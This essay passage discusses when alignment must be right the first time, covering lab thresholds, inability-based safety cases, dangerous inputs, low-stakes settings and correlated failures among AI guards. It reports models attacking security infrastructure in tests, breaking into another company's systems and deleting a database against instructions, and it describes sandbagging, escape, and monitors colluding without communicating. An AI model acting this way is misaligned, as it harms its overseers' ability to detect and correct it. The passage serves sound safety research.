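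No particular model has to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and if automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. (Doubling the rate here means two years' progress in one, so a year that would have brought a 9-fold gain brings an 81-fold gain.) *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, but a rate of progress does not identify which system has to be aligned by the time the threshold is met.

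### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier models had reached only the High level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

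OpenAI had already been slowing down because some of its other models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and says that its largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

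OpenAI's 2025 policy was to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the policy before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising an update. The company never stopped all work on Astra. Whether it kept to the policy depends on whether the controls it introduced that month specified a Critical standard, a judgment that was left to OpenAI.

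The threshold is weak evidence of Astra's goals, so OpenAI planned for both malicious users and a misaligned model acting by itself. To assess the second danger, it took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

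This result is encouraging evidence about the sort of misbehaviour that had just caused trouble. It is weaker evidence that Astra would behave well with much more at stake, because Astra, like the AI offered a fake weapon, may have recognised the test. OpenAI did not rely on the result alone, and released Astra with monitors that read its reasoning and can stop it from acting.

According to OpenAI, Astra also meets the threshold only "with the right tools and access". The Preparedness Framework describes the Critical cyber model as "tool-augmented". Like Yudkowsky's list, the threshold depends partly on where the AI is and what it can use, though it looks like a measure of ability alone.

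### Safety that rests on inability

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations. If an AI cannot carry out a cyberattack or escape, its developers don't need to know whether it would try. The framework still lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can support a decision to deploy.

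Carlsmith expects many safety cases for near-term systems to rely on the claim that an AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. He points out that relying on such a claim is itself a critical try with respect to that claim. If the developers are wrong, they may not get another chance to measure what the AI can do. They still need to be right the first time, but about the AI's abilities instead of what it wants.

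This is often a good trade, since abilities are usually easier to test than motives. But the tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Showing that a model can't do something requires an upper bound on its capabilities, and OpenAI treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound, because somebody may later find better tools or a better way of prompting the model.

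The inability argument is least reliable for misaligned AIs if they hide their abilities, as Yudkowsky worries they would. Researchers call this sandbagging. Suppose developers estimate a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned and a 10% chance that they have underestimated its abilities. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. If sandbagging led developers to underestimate half of all misaligned AIs, the chance of both would be 5%.

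Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies first, in its case on misalignment, on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it did exist, the company's precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of the argument, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that these might change suddenly as models get bigger.

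METR reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. On that view, this source of safety will disappear as models improve, and nobody had shown that alignment could replace it.

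### Weaker systems, sooner

Anyone who accepts one of these lower thresholds has to align ordinary frontier models or have another protection that works. At OpenAI's Critical cyber level, the deadline fell during Astra's development in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies in the near term mostly to AIs that its own staff use, so the deadline can come before the public sees the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, moves the deadline earlier still. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), although it was still working on the framework.

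How well the AI must be aligned depends on how often it runs. If each session carries a chance q of a successful escape, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n sessions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in a million, a million sessions give a 63% chance. A model that almost never misbehaves could still escape within days if it is heavily used and only its good behaviour prevents it. Security and monitoring reduce q, so a developer at this level can tolerate imperfect alignment, which it could not do with an AI able to defeat every safeguard.

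### If people could still catch it

The natural objection to all these thresholds is that crossing them is dangerous but not final. An escaped AI is a serious incident, but people can hunt for it, and what they learn should help them with the next one. If so, an escape is part of the trial and error that, according to first-try arguments, people won't have.

The objection seems correct for resistance to retraining and for a single escape by an AI of about present ability. OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a developer might respond. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging something worrying. If the flag pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour is probably quick enough to interrupt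 a long and clumsy plan, but it could be too slow to stop an AI that needs only one successful copy. The outcome would then depend on the search for that copy.

If that search fails, the effects could reach far beyond one company. The commenter who compared escaped AIs to viruses adds that they could lead to a takeover indirectly, by making it impossible to pause AI development. Governments can agree to stop training new models and can inspect the data centres of everyone who signs, but the agreement wouldn't bind an escaped AI, and the commenter thinks it might look for human defectors or try to sell itself to another country. The escape itself would still be survivable, but people might permanently lose the ability to pause, which they were counting on for later, more dangerous systems.

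The objection applies even less to sabotage than to escape. When an AI escapes, somebody may notice and start looking for it. If an AI corrupts the tests for its successor and nobody notices, there is no incident to investigate, and the company uses the results to train the next model.

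## Critical means placed where misbehaviour could not be undone

Some company thresholds already depend on more than an AI's ability. OpenAI judged that Astra reaches its Critical cyber level when it has the right tools and access, and one of Yudkowsky's dangerous systems is dangerous partly because its developers authorised it to build something. A positional definition makes these circumstances central by calling a situation critical if an AI in it could do something nobody could undo. The same model can therefore be harmless on one machine and critical on another.

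### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith, who has developed this view in most detail, starts from an AI's rogue options, or ways of gaining unintended power. These depend on the AI's abilities, its surroundings and its beliefs about the world. Beliefs matter because an AI won't try an option it wrongly thinks is unavailable.

In an August 2025 essay on giving AIs safe motives, Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option for the AI. "Input" here covers the AI's whole situation, including its history, its tools and the network it runs on, rather than just the text somebody sends it. On a safe input, the AI might still want to go rogue but has no real chance of succeeding.

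Suppose a company asks two copies of a model to tidy up old code. One runs on an isolated machine, while the other has a password that also opens the server where the company keeps the model's weights. Both copies have the same abilities and instructions, but only the copy with the password has a chance to steal the weights.

Sometimes an AI has the same tools in a dangerous session as in a safe one. A company may have enough staff and monitoring software to catch rogue behaviour in only some sessions. Two sessions could then look exactly alike to the AI, though only the unmonitored one would be dangerous.

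What a company calls "deployment" doesn't mark the boundary between safe and dangerous inputs. A training environment with a security hole might give an AI a chance to escape before release, while a released model under close enough supervision might receive only safe inputs.

### A leap with no second chance

Developers can rely on trial and error only with safe inputs. To get good behaviour on dangerous inputs, they have to train and test on other inputs. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and thinks it is the most fundamental problem in controlling AIs' motivations.

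On its own, the problem may be quite easy. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if the friend has never had the chance. In another of his examples, developers train an AI to finish its tasks without pressing a button that would give it more computing power, although the extra power would help with nearly everything. They can't test it with Miami Dolphins fans, but they can leave Jets, Patriots and Bills fans out of the training and check that the AI doesn't press the button when it first meets each group. If it doesn't, they have little reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

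Dolphins fans are an arbitrary group, though, whereas dangerous inputs all offer the AI something that safe inputs don't. Developers can rehearse milder versions of the change from safe to dangerous inputs, for instance by giving an AI a little more freedom and seeing whether it abuses that freedom. Carlsmith thinks such rehearsals would help but might miss some important features of the real change.

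The leap is also harder because developers may be unable to tell whether an AI's work is honest when it is too complicated for them to follow. They may be unable to create some situations in advance, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer. And unlike a bridge or a reactor, an AI may be trying to mislead the people testing it.

Carlsmith breaks the task into four parts. The AI has to follow instructions on safe inputs, and it must not be faking its good behaviour there. That behaviour has to carry over to dangerous inputs despite any other differences between the two. Finally, the instructions have to rule out going rogue. He expects the instructions to be the easiest part, because forbidding an AI to kill people or copy itself off the company's servers doesn't require much philosophy. Making sure the AI isn't faking seems hardest to him, since a competent schemer would behave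 on safe inputs just as a trustworthy AI would.

Developers have to get the leap right more than once, because they will later expose AIs to new sets of dangerous inputs. Each of these leaps is a separate try, with no more room for error than before. One success is some evidence that the methods work, and a powerful AI that really is safe could help prepare the next leap. But a misaligned AI may also pass up an opportunity to misbehave because it expects a better one later.

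Developers have some choice about how large each leap is. Carlsmith wants them to increase an AI's abilities only while it is confined to safe inputs, test the stronger version there, and then widen its options. He compares this to giving a very nice person the chance to kill you and steal your money. You know less about what the person will do if they have just taken a new intelligence-enhancing drug. The advice assumes that developers can change an AI's abilities and its position separately. Where they can, a positional definition helps them plan.

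### Vulnerability conditions

A dangerous input is a particular situation, while Carlsmith's "vulnerability condition" is a broader state. People enter it when an AI, or a set of AIs, would have a non-trivial chance of successfully going rogue if nobody actively limited its options. From then on, safety depends on those limits, the AI's motives, or both.

A narrower version applies when people accept that the AI has dangerous options and rely, at least partly, on its not wanting to take them. Carlsmith calls this vulnerability to motivations. For example, a company might know that its model could hack through the security measures and copy itself out, but trust it not to.

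Vulnerability can also be local or global. An AI that could trick its developers into leaving its values unchanged, but couldn't escape or take over, creates a local vulnerability. The developers might lose control of that model without any serious risk that humanity would lose control. The vulnerability is global if a failure would create a non-trivial chance that humanity loses control, because such a failure might be impossible to correct.

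Carlsmith suggests that people who talk about getting alignment right on the first critical try are claiming that humanity will at some point enter a global vulnerability condition, "or perhaps: a global vulnerability-to-motivations condition". These two readings can date the critical point quite differently. The model described earlier could take over the world with an internet connection and a lot of computing power, but it sits on an isolated machine. If an incautious company would have connected it, the world is already in a global vulnerability condition and the isolation is protecting it. But if the isolation works, nobody is depending on the model's motives yet. The first reading therefore puts the critical point about where a capability definition would, while the second puts it when somebody connects the model.

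People might find either date hard to recognise. Carlsmith gives no figure for a "non-trivial" chance, and he admits it is unclear what AIs would be able to do by default. He pictures a company unconcerned about rogue behaviour, but even that company would restrict its AIs somewhat, because it would want products that are legal and that customers will buy. He also notes that entering a global vulnerability condition needn't end trial and error, since an attempted takeover with little chance of success would probably fail.

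In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) asks his audience to judge separately whether AIs will have a live option to disempower humanity and whether they would be motivated to take it. Someone who thinks the option will never exist can still agree that it would be frightening to depend on an AI to turn it down.

### Low-stakes settings

Paul Christiano defines the opposite case, a low-stakes setting, in which no decision is critical. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The AI may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining fixes the problem before anything irreversible happens. This condition is demanding because it requires that all the AIs in the world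 together can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can retrain it on a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is that the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned AI, is at most some constant times

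ρ × k × √T

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose that the constant is 1, a decision can lose at most £1, and the AI makes 1,000 decisions before retraining catches up. Over a million decisions, the average loss could be as high as £1 per decision, which is the most any decision can lose, so the guarantee is worthless. Over 100 million, the average loss is at most 10p. But if one decision could destroy everything people value, the limit on the total loss would exceed everything there is to lose, so it would guarantee nothing.

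Developers can make a setting safer by reducing the damage one action can do (ρ) or by correcting the AI sooner (k). Both depend largely on where the AI works and who is watching it. A model in a high-stakes setting, where it controls something important, could therefore be much less capable than a model in a low-stakes setting, where its actions are small and slow to take effect.

Christiano's definition is wider than Carlsmith's in that it includes honest mistakes. An AI with no interest in power could still make a single disastrous decision. But low stakes do not guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AIs are doing, things could still get much worse without any single decision being decisive.

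### Tools, permissions and context

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, apply the positional view to policy in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They argue that researchers haven't agreed which abilities would let an AI cause a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. But policymakers can already decide where an AI works and what it may do there, so the playbook concentrates on three things they can change.

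| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The AI's intended use, combined with the specific environment where it works | Transcribing archive documents for the military, or running its targeting |
| Affordances | The "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" that the AI has available | Access to email, or the means to create cloud accounts |
| Permissions | The authorisations the AI has to use its abilities through those affordances | Reading a social media site but not posting on it |

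To take an action, an AI needs both the affordance and the permission. For example, an AI with permission to post on a website can't do so if it can't reach the site. The general advice is to give an AI only what it needs for its task.

The military example shows that an AI's environment alone doesn't determine whether it is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. Both AIs work for the armed forces, but only the one involved in targeting qualifies. A malfunction there would probably do severe harm, though it is not necessarily more likely. In a complex system with little time to respond, one failure could also set off others. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes too. They would refuse to give an AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

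A model of modest ability can be dangerous if it has enough authority. Stix and colleagues mention an AI that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. They class this as a "deviation", too minor and too easy to contain to count as loss of control. But deleting files takes little skill, and the same mistake by an AI with authority over a regional power grid could be much worse.

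A high-stakes context isn't automatically a critical one. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and judged that people could eventually contain 8 of them, perhaps at great cost. They placed only the other 4 in the category for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. A first-try argument about humanity's survival needs a situation of this permanent kind.

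Alignment might not be enough either where an AI's errors could not be undone. Stix and colleagues expect that "pure malfunctions", which don't come from misalignment, might still occasionally occur even if researchers solved alignment. In these placements the system also has to be reliable, and the safest choice may be not to use an AI at all.

### The European code

Affordances also appear in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it agree to consider a model's capabilities, propensities (roughly, its tendencies) and affordances, along with contextual factors, as sources of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the code as requiring companies to look beyond capabilities.

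The code's glossary doesn't define "affordance". The code lists 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" without separating the two. The list includes access to tools, computing power and critical infrastructure, which fit the Apollo definition, but also the number of users, the release strategy and the level of human oversight. The code therefore groups affordances with almost everything else about a model's situation that might make it dangerous.

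The code's details do account for position. It treats the same model with different tools as separate versions, and calls for tests with tool access that matches the expected use. Its definition of "use" also includes use by the company that made the model.

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats this as an essential characteristic of systemic risk, but treats being difficult or impossible to reverse as only a contributing one. A modest model that controls a power grid could therefore be critical under a definition based on where a system is placed, yet fall outside the code's idea of systemic risk.

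### Widening access in stages

If a situation can be critical, it makes sense to move a new model into riskier situations gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Models in research stay in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from other systems. Training has no live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

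A review of this kind is a decision about a leap. The model's abilities may be the same before and after the review, but afterwards it has new tools and deals with more people. The 35-second halt limits how much the model can do before somebody intervenes, much like making k smaller in Christiano's formula, although stopping an AI is not the same as correcting it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

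Staged access worked here, because the failures appeared while the company could still pause the model. The case also shows the risk of relying on the reviews, since good results at one stage had not predicted behaviour at the next. Internal use has to count as deployment, because a model that staff use to write code or run experiments may have more valuable access than any customer would give it.

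AI research is one of the high-stakes contexts on Apollo's list, so a company might also delay that use in particular. It could wait two weeks before letting a new model do research meant to make AI more powerful, which would give staff time to find problems first. The delay would do little against a scheming model patient enough to behave well that long, unless staff could detect scheming without relying on the model's behaviour.

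### What has to be aligned

On the positional view, the AI's behaviour must be aligned in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. Nobody has to show that it would behave well in every imaginable situation, or that it would make a good ruler of the world.

This leaves some room for imperfect motives. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, compares an AI with odd motives to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no human would but is still reliable enough to be useful. The AI could be safe if it turned down every rogue option it actually had. It might do so because it objected to actions such as deceiving people or stealing, even if it didn't share human hopes for the distant future. Carlsmith still thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives would be extremely dangerous. If people have to do it with early generations of AI, he wants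 them to stop as soon as they can.

The deadline comes before the AI enters each dangerous situation, including any during training. Developers can postpone it by keeping the AI out of such situations, but this makes the AI less useful. If an AI locked in a box never meets a dangerous input, its goals don't matter for safety. Each important job people give an AI adds situations in which it has to behave well. A developer who wants to use all of an AI's main abilities therefore needs to understand its behaviour much better than one who wants help with a few narrow tasks.

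This also makes the required standard hard to state in advance, because developers have to predict which dangerous situations the AI will meet, and customers may connect it to things the developers never considered. A promise that a model will be safe "in its intended use" is reliable only to the extent that the company controls how people use it.

### When almost nowhere is safe

The main objection is that an AI's position stops mattering once it is capable enough. Carlsmith accepts much of this. A superintelligence very good at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one very good at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most available security. As an AI's abilities grow, people can test it safely in fewer situations, unless their ability to limit its options also improves.

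A toy example shows how a positional definition could turn into a capability definition. A model has an ability score from 0 to 10 and an access score from 0 (a sealed machine that nobody uses) to 10 (unrestricted access to a company's network). The situation is dangerous when the two scores add up to more than 10. A model with an ability of 2 is dangerous only if its access is above 8, while a model with an ability of 6 is dangerous with any access above 4. At an ability of 10, only the sealed machine is safe, so placing the model carefully means not using it.

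Stix and colleagues face the same problem. They expect that future AIs may persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions, or may bypass restrictions on their own. They warn of a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI has enough ability to cause a loss of control and either has the access it needs or could get it independently. If an AI can get its own access, a list of its current permissions is a poor guide to what it could do.

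The objection is right about extremely capable AIs, but it doesn't show that position is irrelevant for earlier systems. In the toy example, a model with an ability of 6 is safe in some jobs and dangerous in others, and its developers choose which job it gets. If better defences raised the danger line from 10 to 13, even the model with an ability of 10 would be safe with access of up to 3. But Carlsmith warns that restricting a superintelligence this tightly would probably take a lot of work by other AIs of roughly similar ability, and relying on them could leave people vulnerable to several AIs at once.

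No one can measure a model's ability without giving it some position, since even a hacking test has to give it particular tools and a set amount of time.

How long an AI's position continues to matter will depend partly on how fast AIs improve and partly on how much access people give them. Stix and colleagues expect strong economic and strategic incentives to use advanced AIs in high-stakes work with broad permissions. People could then put an AI in a critical position well before any AI could get there without help.

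## Critical means a group of AI systems that could take over together

If people use powerful AIs to guard one another, there may never be a single system that can take over alone. But the guards and the AI they are guarding might still be able to take over together. A collective definition therefore applies "critical" to a set of AI systems, each of which could be harmless by itself.

In 2024 Carlsmith described three advantages that a set of AIs might have. A set has a *coordinated* advantage if its members can work together to take over and would succeed if they did. The other two are *correlated* advantages, which a set has if people would lose power once all its members started seizing it, even without a shared plan. A correlated advantage is short-term if the members must all act within a short period, and long-term if their attempts can be spread over a long one.

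| Advantage | What has to happen for disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | All the members choose to take over, and they coordinate | Hard to avoid, but people could delay it by relying less on AI guards and by blocking coordination |
| Short-term correlated | All the members choose to seek power within a short period | Harder still, because blocking coordination doesn't prevent it |
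| Long-term correlated | All the members choose to seek power at some time in a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to catch one AI before the next |

He gives the example of an AI that escapes from a laboratory and spreads through server farms in one country. Later a second AI does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if the gap is a few days, they face both at once.

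Whether two escapes are too close together depends on how quickly people can recover. Suppose two AIs each escape on a random day of the same year. If people need a week to contain an escape, the chance that the two emergencies overlap is about 4%. If they need six months, the chance is 75%.

Random timing is the favourable case, though. A war or natural disaster could make seizing power more attractive to many AIs at once. So could a visible attempt by one AI, because the others might expect people to clamp down on them if it failed, or want a share of the power if it succeeded. They could join in without exchanging messages, which makes coordinated and correlated takeovers harder to distinguish.

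### Guarding one AI with others

The argument that guarding creates a dangerous group goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI so powerful that only other powerful AIs can stop it from taking over.
2. People will use those other AIs to restrain it.
3. The AI and its guards will then have enough power between them to take over.
4. So they will have a coordinated advantage.

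The first step is plausible because the jobs are hard. Defending a network against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant whose work nobody understands might take another AI that does. Carlsmith thinks this situation is more likely than one in which a single AI could take over. It isn't certain, because people could do some of the guarding with tools whose behaviour they can verify, or with AIs that care only about a short task such as checking code for back doors. In some areas, defence may also be so much easier than attack that weaker guards are enough.

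Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't strictly follow. The guards might have the power to take over without being able to agree on a plan, for instance if they can communicate only through channels that people monitor. Carlsmith thinks blocking coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts it would work for long against highly superintelligent ones.

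Monitoring messages might not be enough, because AIs can coordinate by anticipating one another, as Carlsmith points out in the 2025 essay on AI power-seeking. A monitor could recognise that another AI was misbehaving, guess that both would benefit, and approve the action without any communication between them. Even guards that can't coordinate might each stop working for people at about the same time, so the group could have a correlated advantage.

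The AIs would also have to want to cooperate, and AIs with different goals would have to divide what they won. In the earlier example, an AI with an even chance of success had to value the power at more than 220 units for going rogue to be worthwhile. If five such AIs split the power equally, and each valued its share in proportion to the share's size, each would have to value the whole at more than 1,100 units. Some might do better by making a deal with people instead. Carlsmith asks why a large group of people, or of psychopaths, doesn't get together to steal Bob's belongings. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but so are the trouble of organising the theft, the small share each thief would get, and the lack of any reason to choose Bob.

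Yudkowsky and Soares think their point about Before and After applies equally to superintelligences that police one another. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "we only get one shot at the clever scheme working". They add that the scheme would have to be very clever, since nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care about people.

Having AIs police each other doesn't get around the first-try problem, because an arrangement among several AIs then has to work the first time, instead of one AI's motives. That could still be a big improvement. If a takeover needs every AI to join in, one honest AI could expose it, and people might survive having misaligned most of their AIs. How much this helps depends on how likely the AIs are to go wrong together.

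### One AI or a thousand copies

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model, and they could take over together but no copy could do so alone. Whether the advantage belongs to a single system or a group depends on whether people count the copies as one AI or many.

In 2024 Carlsmith counted copies of an AI as one agent if they shared an ancestry and were working towards the same outcomes in the world, as an altruist's clones would. This included updated versions that kept the same goals, and even new AIs that an older AI had trained to share its goals. It excluded AIs from different companies that happened to want the same thing, and selfish copies that each wanted power for themselves and so were rivals, like the clones of a selfish psychopath.

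By 2025 Carlsmith found this too complicated and wondered whether to treat each copy of a set of weights as a separate AI. Under that rule, the thousand copies would have a coordinated advantage, whereas in 2024 they would have counted as one AI able to take over alone. He admits that the new rule has odd results too. One conversation with a chatbot may use several copies of its weights, though it feels like talking to a single agent. And if one copy escapes and multiplies until its descendants take over, he is inclined to call that a takeover by a single AI, because the loss of control began with one copy.

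A forecast that no single AI will ever be able to take over is much easier to defend under the 2025 rule, but the choice of rule doesn't change how dangerous the copies are. The 2025 rule does draw attention to steps developers can take, such as monitoring messages between copies or giving them different incentives. The older rule is a better reminder that copies with the same weights will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. Carlsmith thinks the important things to track are how easily the AIs could coordinate, whether they would want to, and how closely their alignment is correlated.

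### Failing together without a plan

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that AIs could cause without conspiring. He thinks training may produce AIs that seek influence, because behaving well helps such an AI get through training and gain responsibility. Early on, these AIs make themselves useful and look harmless, though occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, or an automated police system might start seizing resources when people try to shut it down.

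Eventually, society depends on so many of these systems that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning the breakdown of many automated systems at around the same time. An AI that behaved well because people could punish it may then give more weight to how much influence it would have after a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to begin during a war, a serious cyberattack or a similar shock. A few systems fail, which makes the shock worse and pushes other systems into conditions unlike their training, so those fail too. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking AIs that people probably can't get rid of.

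This is a short-term correlated advantage, and it shows how the warning signs could disappear. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to pay for expensive precautions. (The same post also describes a slower loss of human influence, with no sudden breakdown.)

How correlated the AIs' failures are depends partly on how similar the AIs are. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they would probably be very similar. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies, and most other organisations would buy access instead of training their own. Competitors who did train one would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. The first advanced AI would also help build its successors, which would tend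 to inherit its alignment.

If Hubinger is right, the world is unlikely to contain aligned and misaligned AIs at the same time. Misaligned AIs could easily coordinate and wait for the best moment, so nobody would see an early, unsuccessful attempt. Even a definition based on groups then focuses on a single system, the first advanced AI. Its alignment matters enormously, even if it is too weak to take over, because later AIs will probably turn out the same way.

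A commenter objected that AIs built with the same algorithms could still end up with different alignment, because companies fine-tune them (train them further) on different data for different jobs. The commenter added that people often fail to cooperate despite being very similar, and that an incompetent deceptive AI might get caught or one about to be replaced might act too early. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning mostly directs a sufficiently general AI to a particular task without changing its goals, and that an AI would have less reason to hurry if its replacement was likely to share its goals.

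Organisations have not all settled on one AI, although Hubinger's argument might suggest they would. By June 2026 a researcher could test 67 models from 21 providers. But having many providers doesn't guarantee many independent chances of getting alignment right.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each build a powerful AI, and each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the five chances are independent and one misaligned AI is enough for disaster, the risk is

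1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If disaster requires all five to be misaligned, it is

0.1⁵ = 0.001%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw, such as a mistake in a training method everyone uses, makes all five AIs misaligned. To keep each AI's total risk at 10%, its chance of being misaligned when there is no shared flaw has to be 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%.

| Misaligned AIs needed for disaster | Risk if independent | Risk with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
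|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 27.5% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5% |

The shared flaw makes the bottom figure about 5,000 times larger, although no individual AI is less safe. It lowers the top figure because the failures now tend to happen together instead of being spread over many possible worlds. Failing together is therefore safer if one bad AI is enough to cause disaster, but much more dangerous if disaster needs all of them.

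For a coordinated takeover the bottom two rows are upper limits, since misaligned AIs would also have to be able and willing to cooperate.

People's choices partly determine which row applies. If five AIs vote on whether an action is safe and people follow the majority, three bad AIs can approve anything. If a single objection is enough to stop the action, all five have to be bad for an unsafe action to go ahead. This rule would produce more false alarms, and an AI could abuse it by objecting to everything.

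The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%. Dung and Mai also examined seven actual alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many failure conditions, though the techniques do vary. One such condition is that developers refuse to accept a safety technique's cost or the resulting loss of performance. Competition could push all five developers towards that mistake, however different their AIs were.

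### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how closely misalignment is correlated across companies. What researchers have measured is whether models get the same questions wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

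In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

Pairwise comparisons can still hide how often *everything* fails at once, which is what matters if each AI is supposed to catch the others. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this directly with the 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted only 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. (Its closeness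 to the 5% shared flaw in the example above is a coincidence.)

The pattern also appears outside maths. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on some questions the others outvoted a model that was right. A panel of AI guards that decided by majority vote could overrule an honest guard in the same way.

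Some evidence goes against the claim that better models are becoming more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested whether programs written by different models fail on the same inputs. It gave each pair of models a score, where 0 means the overlap expected if their failures were independent. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80. Stronger models generally failed in more distinct ways, so the trend toward similarity may depend on the task. But even 0.80 is well above 0, and none of these studies found models whose errors were close to independent.

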